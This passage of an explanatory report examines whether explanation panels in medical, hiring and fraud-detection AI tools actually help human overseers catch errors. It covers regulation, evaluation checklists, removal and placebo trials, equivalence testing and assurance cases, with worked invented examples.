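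None of EASA's AI guidance is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation-training publisher Halldale, reports that a second proposal will link the specifications to existing aviation rules. Consultation on a third issue of EASA's concept paper, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems, closed in August 2026 (EASA, 2026).

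In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA would also consider letting aviation organisations use AI tools without formally qualifying them if someone fully and independently verifies the tools' outputs, whereas the FDA's exemption criterion requires only that the software be meant to make independent review possible.

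### When a screen or a document is enough

Suppose a hospital buys software that recommends antibiotics. The supplier provides a manual describing the training data, a panel listing the five inputs that mattered most, and a warning not to rely too heavily on the advice. The hospital records which staff attended training. These items could support a claim of compliance with most of the duties above, even if no doctor ever opened the panel.

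One reason to write rules this way is that an inspector can check a manual in an afternoon, while a trial that measures harmful decisions may need to include thousands of decisions. Manuals are also useful to buyers. For example, a hospital that learns from the manual that the developer trained the model only on data from adults can avoid using it on children. But a manual is not evidence of what doctors do when they use the model.

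More detailed checklists don't necessarily solve this. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer 14 items for evaluating explanations in medical AI. It is a voluntary research tool, but they expect regulators to use it too. Sorted by the evidence they produce, the items look like this:

| Evidence | Items |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings | Domain relevance, reasonableness, actionability |
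| Properties of the model or its explanations | Correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness, causal validity, narrative reasoning (how explanations relate to the patient's course), bias and fairness, troubleshooting |
| Written statements | Purpose, interpretation of the findings, limitations |
| Effects on users' decisions | None |

The group of items headed "decision attributes" contains properties such as correctness and consistency, but nothing about the doctor's decision. Actionability comes closest, and clinicians rate it on a four-point scale from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Brankovic and colleagues want explanations to support safe and informed action, but the rating, like a satisfaction score, is only an opinion about what the explanation could do.

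The reasonableness item has a similar problem. It rates how well an explanation agrees with clinicians' own reasoning, and Brankovic and colleagues note that such agreement increases trust. The Portuguese job counsellors became more confident, whether or not they were right, when explanations listed the facts they already cared about. "Correctness" here means agreement with the medical truth, where that is known, so an explanation that marks the real tumour can score well even if the model relied on something else.

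The checklist could still prevent harm by helping developers find bad models before anyone uses them. Most clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have missed the sign of bias in the model's explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as bone. Experts whose only task was to rate the relevance of many explanations would have been much more likely to notice it, and the developers could then have fixed the model.

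The checklist has no item on decisions, which is surprising because Brankovic and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can mislead clinicians and harm decisions. They call the checklist provisional, plan to seek agreement from a wider group of experts, and expect trials at several institutions as more people use it. The checklist would be much more useful with one more item for reporting how often users followed right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation.

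### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green (2022) thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm as well as fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that they assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, which research shows people do poorly. The rules then give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial system on the grounds that a person will check its output, and the agency and supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong.

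In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its method of calculation secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and said that the score must not determine the sentence. It did not require anyone to show that judges who read the warnings would use the score well.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it. If an agency claimed that explanations would help caseworkers catch errors, it would need to have tested that claim.

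His claim about people's abilities is probably too general. The intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of the extreme doses, which is a valuable safeguard even if doctors are much worse at catching subtle mistakes. His claim about legitimacy depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. The promise of oversight did harm if it made a bad system acceptable when the agency would otherwise have dropped it, but if the agency would have used the system anyway, even a weak check may be better than none.

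Other researchers accept much of the diagnosis but want to repair oversight. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that besides correcting errors, people in automated systems can treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow a process down. A benefits office might keep a caseworker in the process even if she made its decisions no more accurate. But Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role the person serves, and a company that cites safety can't switch to dignity as the reason when the person fails to catch errors.

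According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. An explanation can supply only some of the knowledge. A caseworker who understands why the AI is wrong still can't protect anyone if her manager penalises her for overriding it.

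## How can safety value be told apart from mere compliance?

Suppose a hospital's software recommends vasopressor doses and explains each one in an on-screen panel. The panel meets the hospital's legal duties, and the staff like it. To find out whether it also protects patients, the hospital can ask what would change if the panel were removed or its contents replaced. If no safety-relevant outcome would change, the panel is a compliance artefact, meaning it satisfies a requirement without making anyone safer. If doctors would accept dangerous doses more often without it, the panel has safety value, and the size of the increase measures that value.

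### The removal test

Removing the panel shows whether having one matters, and replacing it with a placebo shows whether its content matters. If doctors accept dangerous doses more often after the removal but not after the replacement, the placebo works as well as the real panel. If they accept dangerous doses less often after the removal, the panel is a hazard even if it complies with the rules.

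The hospital should list the safety-relevant outcomes before the test. For a dosing system, these might be dangerous doses accepted, good doses rejected, delays to treatment and calls to a senior colleague. Otherwise it could measure 20 outcomes and report whichever one improved. At the usual 5% threshold, an explanation panel with no effect has about a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" change among 20 independent outcomes.

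An explanation may improve safety in one use but not in another. A list of influential measurements might not help a doctor at the bedside but still help the developer find a fault before release. We can test the developer's use in the same way, by asking whether the developer would have released a worse model without the list.

### Seven methods, from weakest to strongest

| Method | Passes if | Fails if | How to game it |
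|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | The required explanation and instructions exist | Something required is missing | Write more documents |
| Ratings | Users find the explanation clear and useful | Users find it confusing or pointless | Polish the wording, or survey enthusiasts |
| Comprehension test | Users can predict the AI's output or name the reason for it | They do no better than users without the explanation | Coach users for the quiz, or choose easy cases |
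| Removal | Users make fewer harmful decisions with the explanation than without it | They make as many or more | Strip useful facts from the comparison display |
| Placebo replacement | The real explanation prevents more harm than the placebo | The placebo does as well | Use a placebo so absurd that it distracts people |
| Seeded errors | Users catch more planted errors with the explanation | They catch no more | Plant obvious errors, or ones the explanation is sure to expose |
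| Field outcomes | Harmful decisions fall in real work, against a randomised comparison group | They don't fall | Count only the harm that staff report |

The first three methods can reveal faults with few resources, but passing them gives little evidence about whether an interface causes harm. Baer and colleagues varied how accurately highlighting showed the basis of a simulated AI's decisions, and found problems with both ratings and comprehension tests. Participants' ratings of the highlighting were correlated with how well they predicted the AI's decisions only when the highlighting was fully correct. Ratings were therefore uninformative when the highlighting contained errors, which is when users would need a warning.

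How well participants seemed to understand the AI depended on what they were asked. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting could name the pattern that determined the AI's decisions. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern.

The ranking assumes that each of the last three methods keeps the removal test's comparison. Seeding errors without that comparison, as *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* does, provides evidence about the doctors but not about the explanations.

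Field outcomes come last because they are closest to the harm, but they aren't always the most informative evidence. Dangerous advice may be so rare that a hospital would need years to see enough cases. A large trial with realistic seeded errors is then better evidence than a year of work in which nothing happened to go wrong.

### Crossing the advice with the explanation

A more demanding experiment varies the advice and the explanation separately. An explanation is sound if it correctly reports what drove the AI's advice, and faulty otherwise. Suppose the AI recommends too high a dose because someone recorded a 70 kg patient's weight as 170 kg. A sound explanation lists the weight of 170 kg as the main reason, so a doctor who looks at the patient can see the mistake. A faulty explanation instead cites the patient's low blood pressure, which is real but didn't drive the advice, so the mistake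 stays hidden.

Right and wrong advice can each come with either kind of explanation, which gives four combinations, as in the bird-identification experiment. Researchers prepare all four versions of each case and show each doctor only one, chosen at random. Adding versions with no explanation makes six, the number the intensive-care researchers proposed for a follow-up.

The invented results below show how the design separates an explanation that helps doctors judge advice from one that merely persuades them. The last row gives d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong.

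| | No explanation | Useful, sound | Useful, faulty | Persuasive, sound | Persuasive, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80% | 88% | 70% | 90% | 89% |
| Wrong advice followed | 40% | 20% | 42% | 55% | 56% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 2.02 | 0.73 | 1.16 | 1.08 |

Doctors' decisions depend on the content of the useful explanation. They follow half as much wrong advice as they would without it, and they do badly when it is faulty. The persuasive explanation leads them to follow more advice of every kind, and it makes almost no difference whether the reasons are true.

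An ordinary accuracy score would barely distinguish the useful explanation from the persuasive one. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the explanations are sound, accuracy rises from 78% to 87.2% with the useful explanation and to 85.5% with the persuasive one. But in 1,000 decisions, doctors would follow wrong advice 20 times with the useful explanation, 55 times with the persuasive one, and 40 times with no explanation.

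Useful explanations also create a risk, because people who pay attention to reasons can be misled by bad ones. In the example, if more than about 44% of the explanations accompanying correct advice were faulty, doctors would follow correct advice less often than with no explanation. The hospital therefore also needs to test the real system to find out how often its explanations are faulty, and no experiment on doctors can replace that test.

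### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect a benefit or a harm, so it does not show that an explanation is useless. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends that before an experiment to show that two methods perform equally well, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would treat as no difference. They then check where the 95% confidence interval falls relative to that margin.

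In an equivalence test, researchers check whether the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. If it does, the explanation makes no practical difference to that outcome. In a non-inferiority test, they check only whether they can rule out that the explanation makes the outcome worse by more than the margin.

Suppose the hospital's doctors accept 20% of dangerous doses when they see the recommendation alone. Before the trial, the hospital decides that it would not tolerate a rise of three percentage points, which would mean three more patients at risk for every 100 dangerous recommendations. In a trial with 600 dangerous recommendations in each group, doctors accept 20% without the panel and 18% with it. The 95% interval for the change is:

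−2.0 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 600 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 600) × 100 = −2.0 ± 4.4

The interval for the change in harmful acceptances runs from −6.4 to +2.4 points. The panel passes the non-inferiority test because the interval excludes a rise of three points. It fails the equivalence test because it might prevent as many as 6.4 harmful acceptances per 100 dangerous recommendations, nearly a third of all harmful acceptances. The trial doesn't establish whether the panel has this benefit.

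Other invented trials with the same margin would support different conclusions:

| Dangerous recommendations in each group | Accepted without and with the panel | Change in points (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20% and 22% | +2.0 (−7.2 to +11.2) | Inconclusive |
| 600 | 20% and 18% | −2.0 (−6.4 to +2.4) | Not unacceptably worse, benefit unproven |
| 3,700 | 20% and 19.8% | −0.2 (−2.0 to +1.6) | Equivalent: no practical difference |
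| 3,700 | 20% and 15% | −5.0 (−6.7 to −3.3) | Safety value of more than three points |

A conventional analysis would find "no significant difference" in each of the first three trials, but only the third shows that the panel doesn't matter. Even if the panel had no effect, a trial would need about 3,700 dangerous recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. These figures assume that decisions are independent, so a real trial would need more recommendations.

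By this standard, the second fraud experiment leaves the question open. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations "did not improve analysts' performance", but their data don't support so strong a claim. The rough interval for the share of frauds caught was so wide that the result would fail both an equivalence test and a non-inferiority test at any margin a retailer would be likely to accept.

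Baer and colleagues decided in advance to treat a drop in accuracy as negligible if it was under ten percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when the highlighting's overlap with the true region went from 70% to 55%, and the interval (from a fall of 7.0 to a rise of 3.2) ruled out a ten-point drop. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points when the overlap went from 100% to 85%, but this result was inconclusive because the interval ran from a fall of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7.

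They also called an 8.1-point drop "meaningful", although it was smaller than their own margin, because they couldn't rule out a drop larger than that margin. If a bigger study had estimated the same drop more precisely, they might have had to call it small, so the interval is more informative than the label.

The choice of margin can decide the result. In a survey experiment on AI hiring systems, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether applicants valued safeguards more when a system made more mistakes. They set a margin of five percentage points beforehand and also reported results for other margins. The right to appeal passed even at three points, explanations passed at five, and human involvement passed only at seven. A supplier could therefore get almost any result it wanted by choosing its margin after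 seeing the data.

A careless trial can also make a bad explanation look harmless. If doctors rush through the cases or never notice the panel, the two groups will behave alike and the panel may pass the test. Including some faulty explanations partly guards against this, because if they change doctors' decisions, the trial could detect an effect of the panel's content.

### Putting the results into an assurance case

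An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) reports that the United Kingdom requires assurance cases in defence, nuclear power and rail, and that two National Health Service (NHS) safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require them for health software. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so the argument has to include reasons why it is good enough.

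Researchers at the University of York have done much of the work on how explanations fit into these arguments. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) compared two neural networks that predicted whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate (86.5% and 87.1%). A feature attribution method showed that one network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age, and more weight to factors a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other relied more on age and gender.

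McDermid and colleagues argue that a regulator choosing which model to approve should have this information. They warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because a model can discriminate without using such characteristics directly. The attribution helps the regulator ask better questions, which contributes to safety even if no doctor ever sees the attribution.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli use evidence of this kind in a partial safety argument for a ventilator-weaning model. They conclude that explanations can support such an argument but are not enough on their own. Their evidence is about the model's behaviour, so a case for showing explanations to doctors also needs evidence of what doctors do when the model wrongly recommends taking a patient off the ventilator.

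For the dosing panel, part of the case could look like this, using the last trial in the table of invented results and adding a placebo group:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Showing the panel to intensive-care doctors reduces the share of dangerous doses they accept by at least three percentage points |
| Argument | The panel lets doctors notice when the AI has relied on a false or irrelevant fact. If so, they should accept fewer dangerous doses with it than with the advice alone or with a placebo, without rejecting many more good doses |
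| Evidence | Doctors accepted 15% of dangerous doses with the panel, 20% with the advice alone and 19% with the placebo. The reduction was 3.3 to 6.7 points against the advice alone and 2.3 to 5.7 against the placebo. Rejections of good doses rose by at most 1.5 points, within a limit of two points set beforehand |
| Strongest objection | The researchers invented the dangerous doses and the explanations for them. The AI's real mistakes may come with explanations that look sound, and the panel could then make doctors more likely to accept them |

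This objection is serious because the trial's results may not hold on the ward. In the bird experiment, photographs that matched the AI's wrong answer made experts more likely to accept it. The hospital could answer much of the objection by repeating the trial with mistakes the AI has actually made and the explanations it produced for them. That still wouldn't show how doctors will respond after months of use, or after an update changes the AI's mistakes.

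*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends telling decision-makers how much confidence to place in a claim and what the main remaining doubts are. Here, the hospital might be highly confident that the panel helps doctors catch errors like those in the trial, but much less confident that it will keep helping for two years.

If the trial had shown equivalence, the hospital would need to take the panel out of the safety argument and check whether the rest still supported the conclusion. If it didn't, the system would have been relying on protection the panel didn't provide, and the hospital would need another safeguard, such as a hard limit on the dose or a second doctor's approval.

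This check will matter more if health services write explanations into their safety rules. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explainability a routine part of the NHS clinical safety process and a "core safety function". It describes adoption there so far as limited and largely conceptual. Requiring explanations could encourage developers to look for faults they would otherwise miss. But if assessors accept the presence of an explanation as evidence that users can catch errors, the safety case will have the same weakness as a document review.

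### Reasons to explain that have nothing to do with safety

An explanation that prevents no harmful decisions may still be worth having. McDermid and colleagues list six purposes for explanations: clarity, compliance, confidence in a prediction, consent and control, challenging a decision, and continual improvement. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) criticises Ward and Habli's earlier template for assurance cases about interpretability for tying the whole argument to safety. That template leaves out respect for autonomy and informed consent, which can matter even when the decision is correct.

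This objection is right about the removal test, which measures only the outcomes on its list. A rejected job applicant may deserve reasons even if giving them never changes a hiring decision. But an organisation that makes this argument has made a different claim, and it needs different evidence:

| Purpose | Evidence that an explanation serves it |
|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | People with explanations get more wrong decisions overturned, and don't give up on appeals they would have won |
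| Audit | Auditors find more planted faults with the explanations than without them |
| Learning | Users do better later without the AI, or researchers confirm a pattern in new data |
| Respect for persons | People can say correctly what part the AI played and what they can do about it, and feel that the process treated them fairly |

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on the last of these. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random. Offering a "meaningful explanation" made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system. This advantage was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants.

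Applicants didn't value explanations more when mistakes were common, which suggests that they also want them for reasons other than protection against mistakes. The test isn't decisive, because an explanation alone doesn't reverse a rejection. An earlier study by Nussberger and colleagues found that people rated interpretability as less important when the AI was more accurate, which fits better with wanting explanations as protection against mistakes.

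The job seekers also never saw an explanation, only the words "meaningful explanation" in a table with no drawback attached. The experiment therefore measures demand for explanations, not whether any particular explanation meets it. Satisfaction is a better measure of respect than of safety, since feeling fairly treated is part of the aim. But empty reasons can satisfy people too, and an employer that gives applicants empty reasons hasn't treated them with respect, so an explanation has to be true even when the aim is respect.

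The explanation also has to be the right kind. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe which inputs affected a prediction but don't justify using them. An applicant who learns that a gap in employment lowered her score can still ask why it should count against her, and only the people who designed or chose the system can answer that.

Doctors face a similar demand after something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* notes that British healthcare organisations have a legal duty to be open with patients after harm, and that clinicians must be able to justify their decisions. A stored explanation could help them reconstruct what happened, but if it misdescribes the model, the hospital could unknowingly give the patient's family a false account. Showing safety value here requires testing whether the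 explanation is faithful to the model and whether investigators reach more accurate conclusions with it.

Accountability and safety can require the same display. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes an AI that estimated infants' risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from videos. Its developers assumed clinicians wanted to know how the model worked internally. One clinician instead valued being able to rewatch the parts of the video the AI had flagged and judge them herself, because she would be accountable for the final decision. Rewatching them might also help her catch the AI's errors, but her account doesn't show that it does.

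For learning, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) suggests comparing a model's strategies with existing medical knowledge, and adds that the benefits of explainability still need to be proven in practice. The chess puzzles are the right kind of test because players had to solve new ones without help.

Whether respect or fairness requires an explanation is partly a moral question, which no trial can settle. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources. Others put accuracy first. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

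An organisation should state its purposes before it tests the explanation, so that it can't switch its justification from safety to transparency if the safety trial fails. Stating the purposes separately also makes it easier to give each explanation to the person who needs it. If lists of influential inputs slow fraud analysts down without improving their decisions, the retailer can remove the lists from the analysts' screen and keep them for auditors. A lender can give a rejected applicant the reasons for the decision without showing the loan officer a panel that makes bad advice more convincing.
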